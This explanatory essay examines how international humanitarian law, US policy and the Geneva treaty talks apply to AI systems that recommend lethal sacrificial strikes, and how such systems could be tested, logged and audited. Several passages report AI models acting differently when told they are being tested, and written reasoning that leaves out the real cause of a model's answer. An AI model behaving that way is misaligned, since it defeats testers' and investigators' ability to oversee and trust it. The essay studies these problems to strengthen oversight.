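Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction. Under article 51, civilians "shall not be the object of attack" unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and then only while they do so. The article also bans attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, and attacks on civilians in reprisal for the enemy's crimes. It makes no exception for an attack that would save more people than it killed.

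Under Article 52, an army may attack a building only if the building contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. If there is doubt about whether a house or school serves a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it doesn't. A machine that minimised expected harm would instead treat the doubt as a probability. If a school had a 40 per cent chance of containing a command post, the machine would multiply the lives that destroying a command post would save by 0.4 and include the result in its calculation.

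Proportionality, which appears in articles 51 and 57, weighs only harm to civilians and their property against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose that bombing a barracks would kill 300 sleeping conscripts and one cleaner, and would prevent 50 deaths later. The attack would probably be lawful, because soldiers are legitimate targets even when asleep, but a machine that minimised total harm would not carry it out. The same machine would deliberately kill civilians if that reduced total harm, which the law forbids.

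Article 57, on precautions, comes closest to a duty to minimise harm. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians unless circumstances don't permit it. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If bombing either of two bridges would cut a railway for a week, an air force must choose the one in open country over the one in a town. If bombing the country bridge would cut the railway for only a day, the advantages are no longer similar, and the air force may bomb the town bridge as long as the civilian harm isn't excessive.

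Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. Danger to the army's own soldiers is one of those considerations, but no treaty specifies how much danger they must accept. The law therefore does not establish how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives when choosing between an air strike that kills eight civilians and a raid that kills one civilian and five soldiers.

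Article 58 of the protocol requires a government to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations "to the maximum extent feasible". If the protocol had existed in 1944, British ministers would have had to consider this duty before steering the V-1s towards the suburbs. The duty would hardly have settled the matter, because supporters and opponents of the plan could both have claimed to be protecting Londoners.

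### What counts as military advantage

A machine that minimised total harm would count lives saved months later. Whether a commander may lawfully do the same depends on how broadly one reads "concrete and direct military advantage".

The ICRC read the phrase narrowly in its 1987 commentary on the protocol. It said the advantage should be substantial and relatively close, and must consist in gaining ground or weakening the enemy's forces. It also said commanders should disregard gains that would appear only in the long term.

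Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they ratified Additional Protocol I that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole and not of its isolated parts. This matters for deception, as when the Allies also bombed the Pas-de-Calais before the Normandy landings so that the Germans would expect an invasion there. Those raids made sense only as part of the larger operation. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* goes further. Under it, military advantage is not limited to immediate tactical gains and may depend on the strategy of the whole war.

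The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, is also broad. A commander commits a crime only if the expected civilian harm is "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" advantage, which need not be near the target in time or place. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds that this crime covers only intentional attacks in international armed conflicts. But the statute only defines when a court may punish somebody, so an attack that isn't a crime under it can still be unlawful.

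On the ICRC's reading, the hope that a strike will shorten the war is usually too remote to count. The American reading leaves more room for it, which is risky because a planner could justify killing hundreds of civilians in almost any strike by claiming a small chance of ending the war early. If a war kills 10,000 people a month, a 1 per cent chance of ending it six months early gives an expected saving of 600 lives. Requiring the advantage to be concrete and direct excludes such forecasts.

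It is less clear whether saving civilians is a military advantage. Destroying a rocket launcher weakens the enemy, so it counts on any view. But weapons that can't hit anything smaller than a city, like the V-1s, may have little military value. On a strict reading, an army could therefore accept fewer civilian deaths to stop them than to stop a battery of howitzers. That seems perverse, so some lawyers count protecting the attacker's own civilians as part of the advantage. The legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque argues in *Law and Morality at War* (2017) that an attack is proportionate only if it prevents the enemy from inflicting substantially greater harm. His test comes close to weighing lives against lives, but he would still reject a strike that killed 20 people to save 21.

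Protecting an intelligence source raises a different problem. Suppose a spy has revealed where a launcher is, and waiting for the family next door to leave would expose the spy. Destroying the launcher does not itself protect the spy, so on a narrow reading the spy's safety adds nothing to the military advantage. It could still affect whether waiting was feasible. A commander who reads "advantage" broadly might count the spy's value to the whole campaign, but would struggle to call it concrete without knowing what the spy would report next. The case is easier if the target is the enemy office about to identify the spy, because the attack itself then protects the spy.

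Leaving a city unwarned to protect a secret, as in the Coventry legend, falls under article 58, not the proportionality rule. A government would have to argue that a warning was not feasible because it would have revealed the secret.

### A lawful sacrifice and an unlawful one

The strike on the launch site, which would kill 20 civilians to remove a 30 per cent chance of 200 deaths, is probably lawful. The site is a military objective, nobody is aiming at the civilians, and destroying missiles that are ready to fire is a concrete advantage. The commander would still have to take feasible precautions. If a drone could watch the site until evening and give enough warning of a launch, striking at once could be illegal.

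In this case the machine would choose to strike and the law would allow it, but for different reasons. If the chance of an attack fell to 5 per cent, the machine would reject the strike. The law might still allow a commander to strike, because the missiles would remain valuable weapons that the enemy could use against an army as well as a city.

Suppose the enemy's most popular radio presenter urges young men to enlist, and the machine forecasts that killing her would end the war a month sooner and save 3,000 people. She is a civilian. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities treats propaganda as support for the general war effort, and civilians who give such support keep their protection from attack. Article 51 therefore forbids killing her, and deliberately attacking her would be a war crime under the Rome Statute, however certain the forecast and however many people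 her death would save.

An engineer could program a filter to reject that attack, much as Arkin's governor blocks strikes on hospitals. The machine would then obey the law in this case, but it would no longer minimise total harm.

### Whether proportionality requires a human judgement

Proportionality is harder to program because there is no formula for when civilian harm is excessive. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal proposed judging proportionality by what a "reasonable military commander" would decide. The committee admitted that an experienced commander and a human rights lawyer would probably weigh military gains and civilian injuries differently.

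Those who think the law requires a person to decide argue partly that this standard demands a conscientious judgement, which they say a machine cannot make even if its answers look right. They also point out that article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must be able to call it off.

Other lawyers reply that the protocol does not mention human judgement. In their view, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker could expect it to do, so a machine would comply if its decisions always fell within the range that reasonable commanders accept. They see a requirement of human judgement as a new rule that states are free to adopt. This is a fair reading of the text, although the negotiators of 1977 had little reason to mention human judgement when they could take it for granted.

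The American government takes a position between these two. Its *Law of War Manual* places the duties on people, not weapons. A weapon doesn't have to assess proportionality, but the person who uses it must be satisfied beforehand that the attack will be proportionate.

This is sensible for a weapon that searches a stretch of desert for ten minutes. But a commander who sends one to search a city for a day can't know what it will strike or who will be nearby, so they have not really judged the attack. The duty to call off an attack creates a similar difficulty, because a drone without an antenna, like those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia, cannot receive an order to stop. An army should not escape this duty by choosing to leave its attacks unmonitored.

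In September 2026 a UN expert group affirmed in its final report that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. All 128 countries taking part agreed to the text, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. But the report is not binding, and its general requirement of human judgement leaves open whether somebody must judge each attack or may judge a whole mission in advance.

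Even the looser version would be hard to reconcile with a machine that minimised total harm across a war. A minister who switched it on would not know which targets it would choose or whom it would sacrifice. If the minister set its moral weights beforehand, they would know how it compared deaths, but not whether any particular attack would be excessive.

### The American directive

The United States has no general ban on autonomous weapons. Its main policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest update to January 2023.

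The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not define an appropriate level or specify who decides. The wording is deliberately flexible. A person need not approve each shot, and for a ship's defensive gun, appropriate judgement may mean deciding when to turn it on.

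The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. They can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also exempts some weapons that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision, so an air-defence system that had to ration its interceptors might never need the review. It does not cover software that only advises, such as a program that recommends leaving a city unwarned, because it is not a weapon.

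*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that "respect the chain of command". It defines that chain as a succession of individuals through whom authority is exercised. A machine is not an individual in this sense, so one that decided for itself which people to sacrifice would fit the policy badly, much worse than one that applied a commander's instructions. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that somebody can monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not require a person to approve an attack.

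Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended that the update tighten the definitions, because people often confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. But the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* argued that better definitions would achieve little unless engineers also built human control into the weapons.

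Congress may turn parts of the policy into law. A Senate panel approved a defence bill that would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator behind some of these provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The bill doesn't explain what appropriate human judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

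The Pentagon has opposed limits that companies set on the use of their models. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a policy under which suppliers must let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented. If suppliers can't set their own limits, more depends on the directive and on whether officials follow it. A congressional watchdog reported that officials don't always follow their guidelines on AI, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects it surveyed included weapons with software for recognising targets.

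### The Red Cross's proposed rules

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It first proposed both bans in 2021.

All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only within limits on time, area and scale. Armies could use them only in suitable situations, such as where there are no civilians, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

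These limits would affect sacrificial decisions more than the ban on targeting people would. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so an autonomous weapon could attack it in an empty field. If a family lived next door, the proposal would allow only a weapon directed by a person, who would have to decide whether the deaths were justified. The limits would be harder to apply to interceptors, because a city's air defences have to work above civilians.

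If a machine made such decisions better than officers do, the rule would lead to avoidable deaths. Its supporters can answer that a treaty has to suit existing weapons and armies, and that states could amend it once someone showed that the machine was better.

### The conference in Geneva

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty of this kind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement, arguing that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, JURIST reports.

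The convention works by consensus, so one state can block the rest. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is right that the existing rules apply to every weapon, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether those rules require human judgement, which is a reason to settle the question in writing.

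Magnus Løvold, who runs a newsletter on the talks and favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In his account, negotiators cut back the text during the last night. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

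The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the presiding Swiss ambassador, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. Løvold sees a process that Russia or the United States can veto at the end. Both are right, since the expert group has a mandate to draft rules for the first time but no guarantee that they will become binding.

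Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how discussions had already spread from Geneva to New York during 2025. Governments concluded the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention, without needing every military power to agree. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably not bind them either.

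### What Washington and Beijing said

CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* accuses the United States and China of abandoning efforts to restrain military AI. But in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

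*The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Chinese phrase is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is about AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions.

Even if Bessent described the agreement correctly, "involved" could mean approving each strike, supervising a machine that acts by itself, or choosing the machine's moral weights a month before it strikes. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of their meeting.

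## How a sacrificial decision could be checked before, during and after

A government that promised to keep military AI under human control would need a way to show that it had done so. In the launch site example, the strike will certainly kill 20 civilians and may prevent an attack that would kill 200. Lawyers and engineers can examine the AI months before it recommends the strike. On the day, software limits or a person with a veto can stop the strike. Afterwards, investigators can assess whether the recommendation was sound, although they can't observe what would have happened without the strike.

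### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its new weapons as a matter of policy. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings, so outsiders seldom know how thorough a review was.

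A machine that only minimised total harm ought to fail review, because it would kill the enemy's radio presenter whenever it predicted that this would reduce the total. A filter against attacks on civilians would remove that objection, but the reviewers would still have to consider proportionality. They can approve a new artillery shell without knowing where it will land, because a commander will judge each attack. If the machine makes that judgement, they have to examine how it judges as well as its explosives, long before anyone knows who will be living next to the target.

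It is debatable whether article 36 covers software that only gives advice. The phrase "means or method of warfare" is broad, but a government that wanted to avoid a review could argue that a recommendation harms nobody until an officer acts on it. Exempting such software would leave a large gap in the reviews, because officers may follow its advice in most cases.

A review can also go out of date. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that once engineers retrain or update a model, the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers examined. They propose registering a digital fingerprint of the reviewed version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. If a later check produced a different code, the machine would lose some or all of its authority to act. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem changed within nine days while its version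 number stayed the same, so the fingerprint would also have to cover the instructions and filters around the model.

### Testing before use

Engineers can test the machine on thousands of versions of the launch site and look for the point at which it switches from waiting to striking. A machine that minimises expected deaths should switch at the break-even point of 10 per cent. If it switches at 10 per cent when the 20 people at risk are foreigners but at 25 per cent when they are the army's own citizens, the tests have shown that it gives citizens' lives more weight, even though nobody set it to do so.

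Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a machine makes no serious mistake in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials therefore show only that it fails less than once in a hundred. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

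The testers also have to vary what they tell the machine about the test, because all 20 models in Chupilkin's experiment became less willing to start a war when told they were being tested. They could run each scenario three ways, telling the machine that it is a test, that it is a real operation, or nothing. A machine that strikes at 10 per cent in "real" operations and at 30 per cent in tests is unfit for use, whatever its average. But consistent answers would not prove that the machine behaves the same way in war, since it might recognise a test from round numbers and invented place names.

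A more convincing trial would feed the machine live data from real operations and seal its recommendations until the officers had made their own decisions, so a bad recommendation could not kill anyone. Testers would also not have to tell the model that a test was real. A model told this often might come to treat real operations as tests. Such a trial would be slow, and an army at war might not wait for it.

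### Limits during operation

Before a mission, a commander can limit where the machine may attack, for how long and against what. In the launch site example, the order might permit strikes on missile launchers inside a marked area until six in the evening, as long as each strike would probably kill no more than five civilians. Since this strike would kill 20, the software would refer the decision to a named officer.

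A casualty threshold of this kind depends on the machine's estimate. If the machine estimated four deaths where there would be twenty, no officer would see the case. The software should also refer a case to an officer when the upper end of its estimate exceeds the limit or its information is old, as it was at Minab. Each added condition sends officers more cases. In a campaign of 1,000 targets a day, referring 5 per cent would give them 50 cases a day, or about one every half hour, while referring half would leave them less than three minutes for each.

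Somebody must also be able to stop the machine. For a drone out of radio contact, the best substitute is authority that expires automatically when the drone reaches the edge of its authorised area or the authorised period ends. A sacrificial decision may have victims whether the machine acts or stops, although engineers usually treat stopping as the safe choice, and for an attack drone it normally is. If an air-defence machine shut down whenever it lost contact with its commander, it would leave a city unprotected, so its designers might have it follow a simple rule that ministers had approved beforehand. Blycha and colleagues allow for this by letting a principal narrow a machine's authority where ending it abruptly would cause great loss.

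### Whether human approval is a real check

The officer who receives the launch-site case may simply accept the recommendation on the screen. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested how far advice sways future officers. For three months, 62 American military cadets took part in command exercises with an adviser that gathered intelligence and checked targets. Forty-one worked with a talking robot head and 21 with a person. The cadets then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. In the option with the fewest deaths, only civilians died.

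The cadets first answered without help. Their adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21, then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. Thirty cadets changed their answers, 20 with the robot and 10 with the human, so the rate of change was practically the same for both advisers. Next, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 who had changed, 28 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Overall, 19 cadets gave final answers that were more protective of civilians than their first ones, and only one gave a less protective answer.

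Few of the cadets said they were simply following the adviser. Many gave their own reasons, such as the number of lives saved or the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war. One dismissed the robot as a computer program that "does not know moral correctness". Some of the changes in their answers may have been sensible, since advice can remind people of something they had overlooked. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, and the recommendations always came in the same order. But if many officers move towards whichever value appeared last in the machine's advice, their approval partly reflects that advice.

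In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff likewise found that AI advice swayed people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas about as much as human advice did. But advice to follow a moral rule had a reliable effect in Wolff's study, while utilitarian advice had little. The results might differ from those of the American cadets because the cadets knew their advisers well, or because they could change their answers by a single step on a five-point scale.

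In the Belgian study *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack by weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's recommendations influenced their choices, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

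The same team then added time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 69 on average with AI and 75 without it. They attacked in about 60 per cent of the difficult cases, and the paper reports no effect of AI on that rate. The AI could still have influenced individual decisions if it pushed some towards attacking and others away from it. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar task in which the AI was sometimes obviously wrong, found that participants with AI help were more likely to follow bad recommendations, but that time pressure did not make this worse.

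Two studies give more reason for confidence in officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young people from the general public who had attended university to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the public did. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training, and whether it was a human or an AI made no significant difference. This is roughly how a careful officer should treat advice. But the cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had better grounds for trusting themselves.

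The other study found that AI-style labels on films did not significantly influence decisions about whether to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those an AI would add, such as a box around a rifle. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and the trainees could see for themselves what the stranger was holding.

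Human approval is likely to be a better check on what the machine has recognised than on what it has forecast. An officer at the launch site can look at the houses to see whether the machine has identified them correctly, but nobody can confirm a 30 per cent chance of an attack by looking.

An army can test whether its officers' approval is a real check on the machine. If officers record a judgement before they see the recommendation, the army can count how often the machine changes their minds. Recording a judgement first does not always prevent this, since half of the American cadets changed their answers after giving one. A high approval rate proves little, because the machine could be good or the officers could be approving without checking. To find out which, the army could slip false recommendations into exercises and count how many the officers catch. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations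 About Whether or Not to Kill* used a similar method, giving participants in a simulated drone task random advice without telling them it was random. Officers who keep missing the errors need more time, better training or fewer cases.

### What the log must hold

If the officer approves the strike and 20 people die, an inquiry will depend on what the machine and the people around it recorded at the time.

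| Record | At the launch site | What investigators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images, intercepted messages, and the age and source of each | Whether the information was genuine and current |
| Options | Strike now, watch until evening, strike at night, do nothing | Whether a less harmful option was missing |
| Forecasts | 20 deaths from striking, a 30 per cent chance of 200 from waiting, and the range around each | How the estimates compare with later events |
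| Weights and limits | Every death counts equally; above five deaths, ask an officer | Who chose these values, and whether the machine used them |
| Versions | The exact model, instructions, filters and settings | Whether this was the system that the lawyers reviewed |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, what the screen showed, and what the officer thought beforehand | Whether the officer had the time and information to refuse |

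Omand's logged weights would fill only one row of this table. They would show that the commander valued every life equally, but not that the machine had left out the option of watching until evening. The log also has to cover cases where the machine recommended waiting, because people die from those decisions too, and without records of them nobody could later assess the machine's forecasts.

The shooting down of the Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* shows why recording inputs matters. US Navy investigators recovered data tapes from the ship's combat system that showed the aircraft climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. Without the tapes, the inquiry would have had to rely on the memories of frightened people. Writers still disagree about the system's role. Unlike French and Lindsay, Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the aircraft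 correctly and that the crew rejected the result.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

A language model could add a written explanation to the log, for example that the missiles were ready to fire and no other aircraft could arrive in time. A fluent explanation may still omit what led to the recommendation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed models a series of example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

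Models that reason step by step have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour.

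Investigators can test a stated reason by replaying the case with one input changed. They would need the exact version of the system and would have to run it many times, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it recommends the strike in 92 of 100 replays of the original case. The investigators then change the intelligence so that the missiles are a week from being ready. If the model still recommends the strike 90 times, its stated reason probably made little difference. Next they restore the original intelligence and change only the nationality of the 20 civilians to the commander's own. If the model now recommends the strike 35 times, nationality mattered a great deal, even though it did not appear in the explanation.

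A replay can mislead when either of two reasons would have been enough to produce the recommendation. If the launch site also held a command post, removing the missiles from the case might leave the recommendation unchanged, even though the missiles were one reason for it. The investigators would have to remove each reason separately and then both together. The changed case must also remain believable, because a model may respond to a contradiction in the file instead of the intended change. A model that recognised the replay as an inquiry might also behave better than it did in the war.

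Replaying a decision is easier if the machine uses an explicit formula to combine its estimates. Anyone can then recalculate the result with different weights and see exactly where the decision changes. The model's estimates still need testing by trial and error.

### When the prevented harm never happens

Investigators can compare some forecasts with the outcome. If a machine forecast that its strikes over a year would kill 300 civilians and they killed 450, it underestimated the harm. Somebody has to count the dead, which usually means visiting the site or talking to people who live there. Investigators need many cases to check forecasts given as probabilities. About 30 per cent of the attacks that the machine gave a 30 per cent chance of happening should take place.

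This method fails for the deaths that a sacrifice is meant to prevent. If the strike on the launch site was sure to destroy the missiles, none would be launched afterwards, whether the true chance of an attack had been 30 per cent or 3 per cent. The absence of an attack is therefore no evidence for the forecast. The machine's defenders may still treat it as proof that the strike saved lives, and they could do the same after every such strike.

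Cases in which nobody struck are more informative. Suppose the machine recommends striking when the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent, and the army waited in 200 cases where it estimated about 9 per cent. If its estimates were accurate, about 18 attacks should have followed. If there were only six, the machine is probably exaggerating the threat, at least in cases near the threshold. Higher estimates are harder to check because the army usually acts on them, but bad weather or a broken aircraft will sometimes prevent a strike. If 40 strikes were prevented this way when the estimated chance of an attack was 30 per cent, about 12 attacks should have followed. Strikes that an officer cancelled are less useful because the officer may have had good reason to doubt the threat.

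An army could gather better evidence by tossing a coin to decide cases exactly at the break-even point. By the machine's estimate, this would cause no extra deaths on average, and the results would gradually show whether the estimates were right. A strict utilitarian might approve, but some of the 20 people next to a launch site would die because of a coin toss in an experiment, and that would be hard to justify to their families.

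The machine can also record smaller predictions in advance for investigators to check. If it predicts an attack by Friday, it should also be able to predict that fuel trucks will arrive on Wednesday or that crews will leave their barracks. Investigators may later learn what the enemy intended from prisoners and captured papers. A separate team can estimate the threat from the original inputs without knowing what happened, so that hindsight doesn't bias its estimate.

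The machine's estimate of the total lives saved also has to be plausible. If it estimates that 40 strikes prevented 60 deaths each, the total is 2,400. Investigators should be suspicious of that total if the enemy's missiles had killed only 300 people in the previous year, unless the enemy had recently acquired many more missiles.

None of this helps much with the largest sacrifices. A government might only once in a war leave a city unwarned to protect a secret, and one case cannot show whether a forecasting method is reliable. Investigators could still check whether the machine considered a partial warning, how many uncertain steps its forecast contained and who agreed to the decision. They could then judge whether the decision was careful, but they might never learn whether it saved anyone.

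### Secrecy and independent investigators

An enemy who obtained a complete log of the strike would learn how sharp the drone's cameras were and whose messages the army could read. The log would also reveal the casualty threshold, which would help an enemy who used human shields. Governments therefore have good reasons to keep such logs secret, though they could also do so to avoid embarrassment. Britain's wartime codebreaking did not become widely known until the 1970s, when many of the people involved were already dead.

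A government could let judges or legislators with security clearance read the full log, and publish totals that reveal little, such as how many sacrificial recommendations the machine made, how many the officers rejected, how many deaths it predicted and how many investigators counted. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry on the day it was made. When the full record came out decades later, historians could use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had rewritten the entries, though not that the entries were true to begin with. If each entry also contained the fingerprint of the one before it, they could tell whether somebody had removed an entry from the middle.

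Investigators need to be independent of the commander who approved the strike and of the company that built the machine. An officer whose promotion depends on that commander has a reason to be lenient. The company may be the only organisation able to run the old version of its model, and could then block a replay or influence the result. Governments could prevent this by requiring suppliers to preserve every version in military use and give investigators access to it. They should also let investigators publish at least their main findings, which the Pentagon has not done for Minab.

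Air-accident investigation offers a partial model for handling an army's logs. International rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings for anything except accident investigation, partly so that crews will speak freely. An army that treated its logs this way might learn more about its mistakes, because officers would have less reason to hide them. But relatives of the dead might want the logs as evidence for a trial. A court could decide whether to grant access, as it can for cockpit recordings, but officers would then be less sure of their protection.

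### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The most detailed recent plan for keeping such records is Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which is mainly for AI agents in business and government but has a section on defence. A registry would tie a military machine to a responsible legal person, such as a defence ministry, and another record would name the officer accountable for it. Lawyers and planners would pair paragraphs of the rules of engagement and the mission plan with clauses that software can apply.

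A component outside the AI model, called the legal interlock, would compare each proposed act with those clauses. It could allow the act, deny it, or refer it to a person or another authorised system for a decision. Learning software could make the result stricter but could never turn a denial into permission. For some kinds of attack, a commander and a legal officer would both have to approve through separate interlocks. A chip inside the weapon could apply the limits without a radio link, and the weapon's authority would end when it reached them.

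This is a sensible way to enforce a commander's limits, and it would answer some questions that inquiries often struggle with. The standard record contains the machine's identity, the version of each clause, the verdict, the time and a fingerprint of the data the machine sent or received. Investigators could rerun the interlock's rules on the recorded inputs to check whether they produce the same verdict, and could establish who had authorised the attack and under which plan.

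Reviewers could not establish from the standard record whether the attack was wise, because that record doesn't include the options the machine considered, its forecasts or its moral weights. The people drafting a mission plan could require a fuller record. At the launch site, the interlock might confirm that the estimated deaths were within the officer's authority and that the officer had approved. But if the estimated 30 per cent chance of an attack came from a faulty model, every check could work perfectly and the 20 people sacrificed would still die for nothing. Repeating the interlock's verdict would not test the model's reasoning either.

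Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They leave distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and say that a machine under their system would still need an article 36 review. An officer could approve an attack without thinking, and the system would record the approval but not prevent it. The interlock that creates the records might also forge or suppress them, and they have not yet fully analysed that threat.

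Their only worked military example is an imaginary search-and-rescue drone, and they have left lethal weapons to a later paper. They are running simulations to compare the harm AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but have not yet published results.
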